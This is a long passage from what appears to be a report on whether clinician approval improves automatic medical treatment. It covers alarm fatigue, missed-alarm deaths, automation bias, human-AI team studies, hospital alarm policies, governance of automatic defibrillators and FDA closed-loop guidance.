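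## Whether clinicians catch the machine's errors

Clinicians catch many of a machine's errors when they have time and can look at more than its output. In one study of computer ECG readings, physicians corrected the error for about three-quarters of the patients whom the computer had wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. A nurse who must approve a shock has a harder job, because she has to notice the alarm and decide within seconds.

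### How fast nurses respond to alarms

In laboratory experiments, people soon start to ignore an alarm that is usually false, or respond to it more slowly. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) cites a simple version of this pattern, in which nurses who believe that 10% of alarms are real respond to about 10% of them. Only 13% of the ventricular tachycardia (VT) alarms in San Francisco were true. Nurses who followed that pattern would ignore about seven out of eight, including most of the real ones unless they were good at guessing which were real.

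Christopher Bonafide and colleagues looked for the effect at a children's hospital in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015). They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours, using up to six cameras in each patient's room. Half the sessions were in intensive care, with children on ventilators or drugs to support the circulation, and half were on a general ward. For alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through a window or door. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same child in the two hours before each alarm.

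| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: alarms timed | Intensive care: response time | Ward: alarms timed | Ward: response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 70 | 2.8 minutes | 159 | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 122 | 5.3 minutes | 211 | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 27 | 8.5 minutes | 58 | 15.6 minutes |

These times come from a statistical model. In intensive care, the raw medians rose even more steeply, from 1.6 to 16 minutes. On the ward, the median was shortest in the noisiest group, at 8.3 minutes, but a quarter of the alarms in that group went unanswered for almost an hour or longer.

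The study was too small to adjust for how ill the children were or how busy the nurses were, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms in two hours may be slow to respond for other reasons. It also provides little evidence about dangerous rhythms, because only five of the 2,445 alarms for a clinical condition were for a critical arrhythmia, and all five were false.

Bonafide's team then ran a larger study on a ward, of 100 children and 38 nurses, this time adjusting for other influences. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response times. Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to a lethal arrhythmia alarm and 10.4 minutes to respond to others. They were also much quicker when they had only one patient (3.5 minutes, against 10.6 for nurses with more than two)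 or when the same child had already had an alarm that needed treatment.

Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms in that study were actionable. According to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses answered those in under a minute on average, which suggests that they were good at predicting which alarms mattered. This reasoning may be partly circular, because the earlier study counted an alarm as actionable if somebody came and treated the child. A problem that passed before a slow nurse arrived could therefore have been counted as not actionable.

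The larger study is the better evidence, and it weakens the idea that a couple of hours of frequent alarms makes a nurse less responsive to the next one. It doesn't rule out that nurses become less responsive over years, because every nurse in it worked with monitors whose alarms seldom mattered. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in another children's study did not respond to 67% of alarms, often because they judged that the child needed nothing further.

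Staff can be much faster when they are close by. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe ones in 132 seconds. Each additional 128 alarms an hour slowed the response to severe alarms by one second. But confirming an alarm means pressing a button on the monitor, and the researchers could not tell how many alarms were real or what staff did next.

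Clinicians can respond to an alarm quickly but still check it poorly. In a study of intensive care nurses, *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, 61% of responses to alarms were ineffective before training and 53% after it. A response counted as ineffective if the nurse silenced or disabled the alarm without finding the cause, ignored it, or came late.

In the Powerheart's advisory mode, a nurse has some 75 seconds from the start of the arrhythmia to reach the bed and press the buttons. The nurses in Philadelphia took a median of about 72 seconds just to reach a child with a lethal arrhythmia alarm. Nurses in an adult ICU should be faster, but one who starts from outside the room may have no time left to examine the patient.

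### Deaths after missed or silenced alarms

The best-known alarm-related death happened at Massachusetts General Hospital in January 2010. *Did you hear an alarm?* (Bryan, Hopkins and Holden, 2012) gives the hospital's own account. An 89-year-old man was recovering on a surgical ward after developing complete heart block during an abdominal operation. He was due to receive a permanent pacemaker the next day. At about 10:15 a.m. staff found him without a pulse and could not resuscitate him.

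Someone had switched off the alarms for lethal rhythms on the man's monitor and silenced its bedside speaker. The investigators never found out who did this or when. The same quieter two-beep warning sounded first for low oxygen and then, for a long time, for a slow heart rate. Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm deaths for the Boston Globe, reports that the man's heart rate fell for 20 minutes before his heart stopped. None of the ten nurses on duty could recall hearing the beeps or seeing the messages on three hallway signs.

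The hospital named alarm fatigue as one of several causes. The monitoring system was eight months old, and staff wrongly believed that it would always sound for a lethal rhythm. A message on the screens showed that the arrhythmia alarms were off, but nobody recognised what it meant. The hospital later paid the family $850,000, according to CBS News' *Mass. General Settles 'Alarm Fatigue' Death Lawsuit*. A bedside device that could only shock would probably not have saved this patient, because his heart was slowing and he needed pacing.

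Alarms have been found disabled at more than one hospital. Bridi, Louro and da Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, observed the most unstable patients in a Brazilian coronary care unit. The monitors tracked every patient's rhythm, but the arrhythmia alarm was on for only 10 of 49 patients by day and 18 of 39 by night.

Nobody knows how many patients die this way. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, listed 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012 in *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013). Eighty of them were fatal. In 36 of the 98, someone had inappropriately turned an alarm off. Most hospitals report such events voluntarily, and the commission warns that its database holds only a small proportion of them and cannot show trends.

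It also cites 566 alarm-related deaths in the FDA's database of device problems between January 2005 and June 2010. Kowalczyk counted 216 in the same database over almost exactly the same period, probably because she included only patient monitors and left out other devices with alarms, such as ventilators and infusion pumps. Bridi and colleagues give 566 for 2005 to 2008, so the dates for this number, the most quoted one, are uncertain.

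Kowalczyk's 216 cases are more useful for what went wrong than for how often. She reviewed them with the ECRI Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies medical devices:

- In 49 cases the hospital reported that there had been no warning, but the monitor's internal record showed that it had worked. Often the volume was too low.
- In 25, the alarm sounded and staff silenced it, by accident or on purpose.
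- In 40, the alarm did not sound, usually because staff had not set it up properly or switched it on. Only eight cases involved a malfunction or a design flaw.
- In nearly 100, the manufacturer could not establish what had happened or was still investigating.

In one of the worst cases, a monitor gave at least 19 alarms for dangerous rhythms over nearly two hours, and staff silenced them at the central station without treating the patient, who died. But the manufacturers wrote these reports and had an interest in finding that their monitors had worked.

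Analysts at the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority searched the state's event reports from June 2004 to December 2010 and linked 35 deaths to how staff had managed monitor alarms. An ECRI analyst told Kowalczyk that many of these patients were elderly and extremely ill, and that it was unclear whether a faster response would have saved them. The counts show that people sometimes miss a correct alarm with fatal results, but they can't be turned into a rate to compare with a device's own errors, because hospitals don't report the alarms that nurses answered in time.

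### Wrong readings that doctors leave uncorrected

A clinician who does look at the machine's output may accept it too readily. *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) provides the clearest clinical evidence. The researchers reread 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients in which the computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation (AF). According to results quoted on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, 442 of the computer's readings (19%) were wrong, affecting 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the ECG did not correct the mistake. Some were then treated for AF they did not have, with rhythm drugs or with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting and can cause serious bleeding.

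Physicians corrected the computer for 290 of the 382 patients it had wrongly labelled with AF. Their review was a useful safeguard, but it missed the errors for the other 92 patients even though it had no deadline. About one in 12 of all the patients whom the computer labelled with AF kept a false diagnosis. The study included only ECGs that the computer had called AF, so it cannot show how often physicians noticed AF that the computer had missed.

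It also cannot show why the errors were not corrected. The physicians may have deferred to the computer, or they may have misread the ECG themselves. In a 2003 experiment, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti separated these two explanations by giving medical residents ECGs with and without a computer reading. Correct readings made the residents more accurate, but when the computer was wrong, they gave its wrong answer more often if they had seen it. This is automation bias, and it comes from the same trust that helps readers when the computer is right.

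Doctors also make mistakes without a computer's help. In *Accuracy of diagnosing atrial flutter and atrial fibrillation* (2010), hospital internists misdiagnosed atrial flutter in 25 of 37 cases, but AF in only 7 of 219. In 1999, Knight and colleagues described patients whom doctors had treated for VT when the trace showed only artefact. A detector that shocks a patient because it mistakes artefact from toothbrushing for VT is making an error that cardiologists have also made, even with more time to read the trace.

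The internists made more of their mistakes on poor-quality ECGs, and this limits how much a second look at the same trace can achieve. Suppose a nurse mistakes one artefact in ten for VT. She might still misread half of the artefacts that trigger an alert, because the detector raises one only for those that look most like VT. She would then stop only half of the false shocks, rather than nine in ten. To do better, she needs to look at something other than the trace.

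A monitor can show the wrong patient's heart rhythm. The Maryland Office of Health Care Quality (2006) warned hospitals about a case in which the patient in bed B was connected to the monitor for neighbouring bed A. Staff gave patient A diltiazem, a drug that slows the heart, on the basis of patient B's rhythm. They discovered the mix-up only when patient B went for a test and patient A's monitor went blank. Both patients had similar arrhythmias and neither came to harm. A clinician's approval did not prevent the error because the clinician was looking at the same wrong screen. A closed-loop system with the same wiring could have done worse by repeatedly raising A's dose because B's heart did not slow down. Feeling patient A's pulse while watching the screen might have exposed the error.

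### Clinicians working with AI

Most recent experiments on human checking concern AI in general. In the analysis of 52 studies that Gupta cites in the Hindustan Times, fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar pattern when they combined 420 papers from many fields in which people worked with generative AI. They measured differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35.

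The second result is the relevant one for approval. If the machine performs better than the person and adding the person lowers the score, the person is, on average, overruling correct answers more than wrong ones. The comparison is demanding, though, because the team has to beat whichever of the two did better in each experiment, and luck partly determines which that is. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

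Results differed greatly between cases, which the average doesn't show. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a breakdown of results from an earlier analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which covered 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI. When the person was the better judge, the person and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the two together did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

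This suggests asking, for each question an arrhythmia raises, whether the clinician or the machine is the better judge. A good detector can monitor a rhythm for 24 hours without fatigue, while a nurse knows things about the patient that the ECG doesn't show. Asking her to check the detector's reading of the ECG gives her the part of the job she is weakest at. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they regard this as a hypothesis to test. They also excluded studies of simple classifiers and rule-based aids, which include most bedside monitors.

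Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone in the studies that tested both, though they call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain. According to the Hindustan Times, a 2026 trial in Kenya found that AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce the number of treatments that failed.

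*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a randomised study of physicians giving medical consultations, found that physicians often left the AI's good recommendations out of their answers, the opposite of automation bias. AI help produced modest gains, but the physicians still scored below the best AI systems on their own. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages with the AI. If they had included all of its good recommendations, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the AI alone. The physicians evidently knew things that the AI missed, but an approval step loses the benefit of combining their knowledge with the AI's if clinicians discard its good advice.

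### What the successful checks have in common

People do stop errors in some settings. The physicians in the AF study corrected most of the computer's mistakes, and staff in Utah refused most of the ventilator program's incorrect instructions. In the European trial of the bedside shock device, advisory mode kept false detections from becoming shocks.

All of these people had time, or the investigators had made sure that nothing happened without them. The Utah staff also had information that the program lacked. A nurse checking a proposed shock could look at the arterial pressure, feel for a pulse, or speak to the patient and see whether he answers. The device should show all the information it has on one screen. In Philadelphia, the monitors sent alarms to nurses' phones with only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurses had no information with which to judge the alarm.

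The number of alerts matters too, even if the evidence for alarm fatigue is mixed, because each one takes a nurse away from other work. *The Clinical Utility of Traditional and Machine Learning Alarms* (2026) compared alarm methods on stored data from 526 acutely ill patients receiving hospital care at home. Ordinary threshold alarms would have sounded about three times per patient per day, with 7% of alarms clinically useful. A machine-learning method cut this to less than one a day, with 18% useful. A conventional score based on vital signs did better on both counts, with one alarm every eight days and 25% useful. Even with this score, three out of four alarms would have sent someone to check on a patient unnecessarily.

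Cutting alerts also gives clinicians less practice at spotting errors, which people get better at by seeing them. If a shock device were wrong once every 76 patient-days, as in Atlanta, a ten-bed unit that attached it to every patient would have a false detection about once a week. But a nurse who works 36 hours a week and looks after two of the ten patients would see one only about twice a year, and a more accurate device would give her even less practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined all 74 studies behind an earlier pessimistic analysis of human-AI teams. It argues that the poor results arose partly because the experiments were designed with too little attention to how people learn. Hospital staff would need regular drills that include false detections, and would need to be told afterwards whether they had been right.

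### When approval is worth the delay

Approval does more good than harm when:

wrong treatments stopped × harm of each > right treatments delayed × harm of the delay + right treatments refused × harm of the refusal

Suppose a hypothetical device proposes 100 shocks for VF, 60 of them right and 40 wrong. The nurse stops 30 of the wrong ones, the same three-quarters that physicians caught when they checked AF readings with no time limit. She also refuses or misses 3 of the right ones, and waiting for her approval delays the other 57 by a minute, which lowers each patient's chance of survival from 40% to 36%. The delay would cause about 2.3 additional deaths. If the three untreated patients all die, that adds another 1.2 deaths compared with shocking them promptly.

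Requiring approval would then prevent 30 unnecessary shocks but cause 3.5 additional deaths, so it would be worthwhile only if each unnecessary shock did more than a tenth as much harm as a death. A shock to a conscious patient is painful and can occasionally cause a dangerous rhythm, but it seems very unlikely to be that harmful. If a nurse standing at the bed can answer in ten seconds, the number of additional deaths falls to about 1.6, most of them because she wrongly refuses a shock.

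The result also depends on how often the device is wrong. If only 5 of the 100 proposed shocks were right, requiring approval would stop about 71 wrong ones and lose roughly 0.3 lives, which looks like a much better trade-off. Human checks are therefore far more important for a poor detector than for a good one.

Waiting for a doctor's approval does almost no harm when a drug is meant to slow the heart rate in a stable patient with atrial fibrillation. If the doctor takes 20 minutes to approve a dose, the patient's heart rate stays fast for 20 minutes longer. Approval could therefore be worthwhile even if the doctor stopped only one wrong dose in four, as long as good doses were not often refused.

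### Experiments that would measure it

Few existing studies can measure what a person's approval adds, because that requires comparing a machine that a person checks with the same machine acting alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons that Vaccaro and colleagues collected came from experiments that tested the AI by itself.

A hospital could first study how nurses review proposed shocks with the device's shocks disabled, so that it couldn't give anyone a mistaken one. The device would send each proposed shock to the nurse, and researchers would record whether she approved it and how long she took. Staff would treat any real arrest as usual. For each proposal, the researchers could randomly show her either the ECG that triggered the device or all the leads and the pulse wave. Real VF is rare, so they would also need unannounced drills to measure how often nurses refuse a shock that a patient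 needs.

If that went well, they could randomly assign patients to advisory or automatic mode on a working device. If automatic mode gave one mistaken shock every 76 patient-days, and requiring a clinician's approval prevented three out of four, about 1,500 patient-days in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. That is ten times the monitoring in Atlanta, and the trial would have to be even larger if the errors clustered in a few patients. It would still be far too small to show which mode saves more lives.

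For drugs, the first step could follow the 2003 ECG experiment. Clinicians would review the records of real patients with AF, each randomly assigned a correct recommendation from the program, a wrong one or none. A panel with access to the later results would judge the clinicians' decisions. Wrong recommendations should be about as rare as they would be in practice, because people check much more carefully when they expect a third of the answers to be wrong.

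A bedside trial could then assign stable patients with AF to usual care, to a program that needs a clinician's approval for every dose, or to the same program acting on its own within preset limits. It would compare episodes of low blood pressure, hours spent above the target heart rate, and doses that the panel considered wrong. It should also record how long each proposed dose waited for an answer, since busy staff may not notice some proposals.

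## How hospitals assign decisions and manage alarms

In the 1960s, hospitals began to let nurses shock a patient in ventricular fibrillation (VF) without waiting for a doctor. They trained the nurses first and agreed on the rules in advance. A hospital could govern an automatic device in much the same way. Most treatment still starts with a nurse answering an alarm, so hospitals have also tried to make alarms fewer and more useful. A programme in Boston cut alarms by nine-tenths and one in San Antonio cut them by a third, but neither was large enough to show whether patients were safer.

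### How nurses came to defibrillate

For years, American nurses deferred to any doctor present during a cardiac arrest, but at night, when no doctor was around, they could use their own judgement and start resuscitation. Some called this arrangement "sundown syndrome", according to the University of Virginia School of Nursing.

Coronary care units made this night-time exception normal practice. In 1961, the Scottish physician Desmond Julian proposed putting heart-attack patients in one place, monitoring their heart rhythms continuously, and training the nurses there to start resuscitation. Bethany Hospital in Kansas City opened the first American unit in 1962. *Creating Coronary Care Units and Empowering Nurses* describes how nurses in these units learned to begin life-saving treatment without a physician present.

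Reading an ECG is diagnosis and giving a shock is treatment, and both had been doctors' work. As more units opened, people questioned whether a nurse's licence covered either. At Presbyterian Hospital in Philadelphia, the doctors Lawrence Meltzer and J. Roderick Kitchell and the nurse Rose Pinneo found in a study that nurses could handle monitoring and defibrillation. Their manual helped thousands of nurses learn to read ECGs.

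*The history of the coronary care unit* (2005) reports that trained nurses eliminated delays in treatment and that deaths fell significantly. Coronary care units introduced continuous monitoring, defibrillators and organised resuscitation at the same time, so the fall in deaths doesn't show how much the nurses' new authority contributed. But detecting VF at night is of little use if the only person allowed to treat it is at home.

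A standing order puts this kind of authority in writing. A doctor signs it in advance so that other staff can treat patients without a fresh order each time. A hypothetical standing order for VF might let any nurse who has passed the unit's training give a shock if the monitor shows VF and she can feel no pulse. It would require her to start compressions immediately afterwards while a colleague calls the doctor. It would also bar her from doing some things alone, such as shocking a conscious patient in ventricular tachycardia (VT).

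Programming an automatic device is similar to writing a standing order for nurses, except that a nurse can check for a pulse. An automatic external cardioverter-defibrillator (AECD) like the Powerheart worked from the ECG alone, so a hospital couldn't simply copy its standing order into the device's settings. The hospital would have to replace the "no pulse" condition with something the device measures, or use the device only in patients for whom the ECG is a safe enough guide.

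### Cutting alarms, and what each cut can hide

Boston Medical Center reported one of the largest reductions in alarms, on a cardiology ward. Its monitors had been giving only lower-level warnings before life-threatening arrhythmias. *How to Combat Alarm Fatigue* (Linson, 2014) describes how the hospital turned those warnings into crisis alarms, which require an immediate response, and had nurses adjust the settings for each patient. The total probably fell because a nurse who has to respond every time has good reason to fix the cause or change an unsuitable limit.

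Audible alarms dropped from 12,546 a day to 1,424, or from about one every seven seconds to one a minute. The hospital bought no new equipment, and by January 2013 it had extended the scheme to 310 of its 332 medical and surgical beds. Staff reported no harm linked to heart monitoring during the six-week pilot. That is only mildly reassuring, because a rare arrhythmia might not occur on one ward in six weeks, and staff can report a missed alarm only if someone notices that it should have sounded.

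The results were more modest in a 20-bed heart and transplant ICU in San Antonio. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve*, changed 17 default settings and retrained the nurses. Alarms fell from 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day, or by about a third. (The published figure of 24% compares the total counts, but the unit had more patient-days in the second period.)

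About 94% of that fall came from eight types of alarm that the unit switched off, including those for paired extra beats, pauses and atrial fibrillation (AF). Other alarms were about as frequent as before. Low-oxygen alarms rose slightly, from 9.6 to 10.0 per patient per day, even though the monitors now averaged the reading over ten seconds. Of the 24 nurses who completed surveys before and after, most felt the same about alarms as they had at the start, and half still wanted more training.

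Switching an alarm off is safe only if another one covers the same danger. The San Antonio team kept an alarm for irregular heart rate, which would also detect AF. It lowered the limit for extra beats from ten a minute to six to make up for the extra-beat alarms it had removed. But a long pause would now set off an alarm only if it lasted long enough to count as asystole or brought the measured heart rate below the alarm limit.

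Default heart-rate alarm limits differ between hospitals. The upper limit was 120 beats a minute in the medical ICU described in *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, and 130 in the five ICUs analysed in *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units*. A patient in AF at 125 would set off an alarm in the first hospital but not in the second. In principle, nurses solve this by setting limits for each patient.

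In practice, staff in those five ICUs changed the heart-rate limits for only 51% of the patients who had heart-rate alarms, and the first change came after a median of 17.9 hours. The changes were small, typically five beats per minute on the upper limit and one on the lower, and they did not reduce the number of alarms. If the upper limit is raised to 135, for example, a patient whose heart rate drifts between 130 and 145 will keep setting off the alarm.

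Training made some difference in the Iranian ICU that introduced a manual on alarms. The share of observed alarms that came from monitors with individual limits rose from zero to about 14%, according to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*. False alarms fell from 552 to 255 in 100 hours of observation. But true alarms rose from 141 to 262, which training alone can hardly explain, so the patients were probably different too. Individual limits also carry a risk, because a limit that suits a patient in the morning may hide a deterioration that night unless someone reviews it at each change of shift.

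Delaying an alarm briefly filters out problems that correct themselves. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that an extra ten seconds could remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms and 55% of slow-heart-rate alarms. Also lowering the heart-rate limit from 40 to 35 beats per minute might remove up to 97% of the slow-heart-rate alarms. The lower limit may not be safe, however, since anaesthetists in one survey thought the alarm should sound at 48 on average. Hospitals have to choose the delay separately for each alarm, because ten seconds matters much more in VF than in a brief dip in oxygen, where it matters little.

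Changing the electrodes every day is probably the least risky measure. The Iranian report cites a study by Maria Cvach and colleagues in which daily changes reduced alarms per bed by 47% in a medical progressive care unit, a step below intensive care, and by 44% in a coronary care unit. The number of high-priority alarms stayed the same. The monitor loses the signal for a minute or two during each change, and a nurse may put a new electrode in the wrong place.

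Hospitals can also forward alarms to nurses' phones, but this can just move the noise from the bedside to their phones. Cvach also worked with Lehet, Lopez and colleagues on a project that used phones more selectively. Nurses on four wards received a message when a patient had more alarms than the unit's average, which prompted them to adjust that patient's alarm limits. The total duration of alarms fell significantly. Targeting such patients makes sense, given that a single patient caused 45% of the arrhythmia alarms that nurses checked in San Francisco. When an alarm is urgent, the nurse who receives the message may be unable to leave another patient, so the system needs to try a second person within seconds.

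### Technicians who watch the screens

A nurse cannot watch a monitor while washing or medicating another patient. Cleveland Clinic assigned the monitoring to technicians in an off-site central unit, who follow the heart rhythms of patients outside intensive care and alert ward staff. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* summarises the results. The technicians gave accurate early notice in 79% of emergency-team calls that followed a change in heart rate or rhythm. They could also call the team themselves if they thought an arrest was coming, and 93% of the patients who then arrested regained circulation.

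The 93% figure is impressive, but it has no comparison group. The technicians chose when to call the team directly and may have done so in the clearest cases, where staff had the best chance of arriving in time.

About 42% of the technicians' notifications concerned problems such as a failed lead or a lost signal. Those calls are useful because the monitor cannot detect an arrhythmia once the electrodes have come off. But the technician still has to reach someone who can go to the bedside and look. A technician watching an AECD would have the same limitation, since she could not feel for a pulse herself, although she might recognise a movement artefact that a busy nurse would miss.

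Cleveland Clinic also tried to monitor fewer patients by introducing standard criteria in 2014 for who needed a monitor. The following year, nuisance alarms still made up 49% of alarms outside its ICUs, or about 14,000 a month, according to its paper *A Bundled Approach to Reducing Nuisance Telemetry Alarms*.

The case for monitoring fewer patients is strong on general wards. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain in which the monitor changed treatment for only 0.2% of them, while producing 4.7 alarms an hour. The danger is that an arrhythmia could go unnoticed until an unmonitored patient collapses. A group of ten hospitals tested this by building the American Heart Association's criteria into its electronic ordering system. *Aligning cardiac monitoring with American Heart Association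 Guidelines* compared 117,814 hospital stays before the change with 49,006 after it. Monitoring fell significantly, while outcomes, including deaths, did not change significantly. All ICU patients need a monitor, but not all need shock pads, and a hospital could use similar criteria to choose patients for an AECD.

### The Joint Commission's alarm requirement

The Joint Commission set a goal on alarms in 2003 and retired it in 2005 because it thought the problem had received enough attention. It reconsidered after reports of deaths following missed alarms. In its 2012 survey, 70% of respondents believed that alarms were managed effectively, but fewer than half had an organisation-wide process. The Joint Commission's *Alarm system safety* (2013) set out a new goal in four parts, with deadlines from 2014 to 2016.

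Two of the four parts remain. The requirement to educate staff no longer appeared in the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2024), which took effect in January 2025. A year later, the organisation replaced all of those goals with "National Performance Goals", a chapter for requirements that go beyond federal regulation (Joint Commission, 2025). The Joint Commission's *Prepublication Standards* (2025) list what happened to each old requirement.

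| Requirement | Original deadline | January 2025 | Since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders make alarm safety a priority | 1 July 2014 | In force | Deleted |
| The hospital identifies its most important alarms | During 2014 | In force | In force |
| The hospital has written policies for managing them | 1 January 2016 | In force | In force |
| The hospital educates staff about alarm systems | 1 January 2016 | No longer listed | Not listed |

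The more concrete parts survive in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which require a hospital's written policy to state who may set an alarm's limits, who may change them, who may turn the alarm off, and when. The policy must also cover how staff respond to alarms and check that the alarms work. Massachusetts General needed such a policy in 2010, when investigators could not establish who had turned off a dying man's alarms.

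The requirement sets no limit, delay or response time. In 2013 some respondents objected that nobody agreed on the right solutions, and the Joint Commission left the details to each hospital. So a hospital could have a complete policy and still leave half its patients on default limits. Dropping the education requirement also seems unfortunate, since half the nurses surveyed in San Antonio wanted more training even after they had just received some.

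### Governing a device that treats by itself

Maimonides Medical Center in Brooklyn used AECDs in routine care. HospiMedica's *Automatic Defibrillators Boost Cardiac Arrest Survival* (2002) reports that the hospital installed the Powerheart in its ICUs, cardiac units, monitored wards and emergency room, and increased the number of devices from 68 to 104 after the first four months. Every patient the devices treated returned to a normal rhythm within seconds, without the resuscitation team. The article doesn't give the number of treatments or mention mistaken shocks. It doesn't describe who ordered the device for a patient, set its limits or reviewed its actions.

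In September 2025 the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops guidance on medical AI, published recommendations on hospital AI that address some of these issues. Becker's Hospital Review's *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* lists seven elements, which are governance, patient privacy, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Hospitals should have written policies and give named roles to people with technical experience, according to Duane Morris' *Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI Issue Guidance on Provider Use* (2025). They should also test each tool on local data and train staff according to their role (*New guidance on responsible use of AI*, 2026).

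CHAI presents the guidance as voluntary help for organisations that govern themselves. *Joint Commission Releases Voluntary Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*, in 24x7, reports that the certification that followed is also voluntary. The guidance's recommendations are general, so a hospital would have to work out how they apply to a device that can shock a patient. A device with fixed rules, like the Powerheart, may not count as AI, but it needs the same supervision.

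In a reasonable arrangement, a doctor would first prescribe the device for a particular patient, using criteria agreed on by the hospital's heart and intensive care specialists. The prescription should expire, perhaps after 24 hours, so that someone has to reconsider it as the patient's condition changes. It also has to reflect any new instruction about resuscitation. Nurses in San Antonio complained that they could not enter a do-not-resuscitate order in their new monitors. With an automatic device, the same gap could lead to shocks that the patient had refused.

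The unit would set the default limits, and the prescribing doctor would adjust them. San Antonio is a good model for setting the defaults. Three experienced nurses and a representative of the manufacturer drafted the changes, and the unit's doctors, managers, educators and bedside nurses then reviewed and approved them. Only the manufacturer could alter two of the settings, so a hospital should find out which limits it will not control before it buys a device.

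Since staff often take most of a day to adjust a heart-rate alarm, the AECD should stay in advisory mode until the doctor has confirmed the limits for that patient. Someone must also check every device after the defaults change. The San Antonio team missed one monitor, which then produced 130 alarms that the new settings would have prevented. An AECD missed in the same way might shock patients at the old heart-rate threshold.

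The device should alert the bedside nurse when it starts charging, so the nurse can cancel the shock, and it should call the resuscitation team if it delivers one. The team should come even if the first shock works, because the arrhythmia can return within seconds, as it did in the Atlanta trial.

Any clinician at the bedside should be able to stop the device without asking permission. Turning automatic treatment back on should require a doctor, who can first find out why the clinician stopped it. The display must make it obvious that the device is off, unlike the message about disabled alarms that staff at Massachusetts General did not understand.

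Hospitals already have a suitable committee to review the device's log. The Joint Commission requires a committee from several professions to review resuscitation cases, and requires hospitals to assess the risks of one high-risk process at least every 18 months. *Joint Commission 2026 Physical Environment Standards* (Bernstein, 2026) notes that hospitals must also have a way to report and investigate equipment failures and user errors. A mistaken shock to a conscious patient is not a resuscitation case, so the committee would have to ask for records of every shock, cancelled shock and missed arrhythmia. It should compare the log with a separate ECG recording, as the European investigators did, because a device that misclassifies movement as VF will also log it as VF.

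The committee should also decide in advance when to suspend automatic mode. For example, it could do so after two mistaken shocks within 300 patient-days, which is a month in a ten-bed unit with a device on every patient. If the device gave one mistaken shock every 76 patient-days, as in Atlanta, this rule would suspend it within the month about 90% of the time. If the true rate were one in 1,000 patient-days, the rule would suspend it unnecessarily only about 4% of the time. Both figures assume that errors are independent, but one patient with small QRS complexes could cause both shocks. In that case, the right response might be to take the device off that patient and leave the others protected.

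Even a busy unit would need years to measure a low error rate precisely. At one mistaken shock per 1,000 patient-days, a ten-bed unit would have three or four a year, too few to show whether the device fails more often in a particular kind of patient. Hospitals would need to pool their reports to find that out, but reporting is voluntary under the present guidance.

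## What regulators require of automatic treatment and its supervision

Regulators in the United States and Europe allow machines to treat patients without a clinician approving each treatment. Implanted defibrillators have done so for decades, and some insulin pumps now adjust their own doses. Regulators want more evidence when a device acts alone. If a manufacturer relies on a nurse or doctor to prevent harm, the FDA also expects evidence that the nurse or doctor can act in time.

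In 2013 the FDA approved Sedasys, a partly automatic system that infused the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel and stomach and reduced or stopped the infusion when it detected signs of oversedation. The FDA limited it to relatively healthy adults and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in 2016 after poor sales. The bedside AECD also had few buyers despite the regulator's permission.

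### The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

The most relevant American document is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It covers devices that measure something in the patient's body and automatically adjust a treatment to control it, such as ventilators, insulin pumps and systems that adjust a drug according to blood pressure. A pump that slows the heart according to the ECG would fit this description. The examples do not include defibrillators, and a single shock is hardly a continuous adjustment, but much of the advice on sensors and users would also apply to them.

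The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law. It also doesn't specify a device's risk class or how to design its clinical trials.

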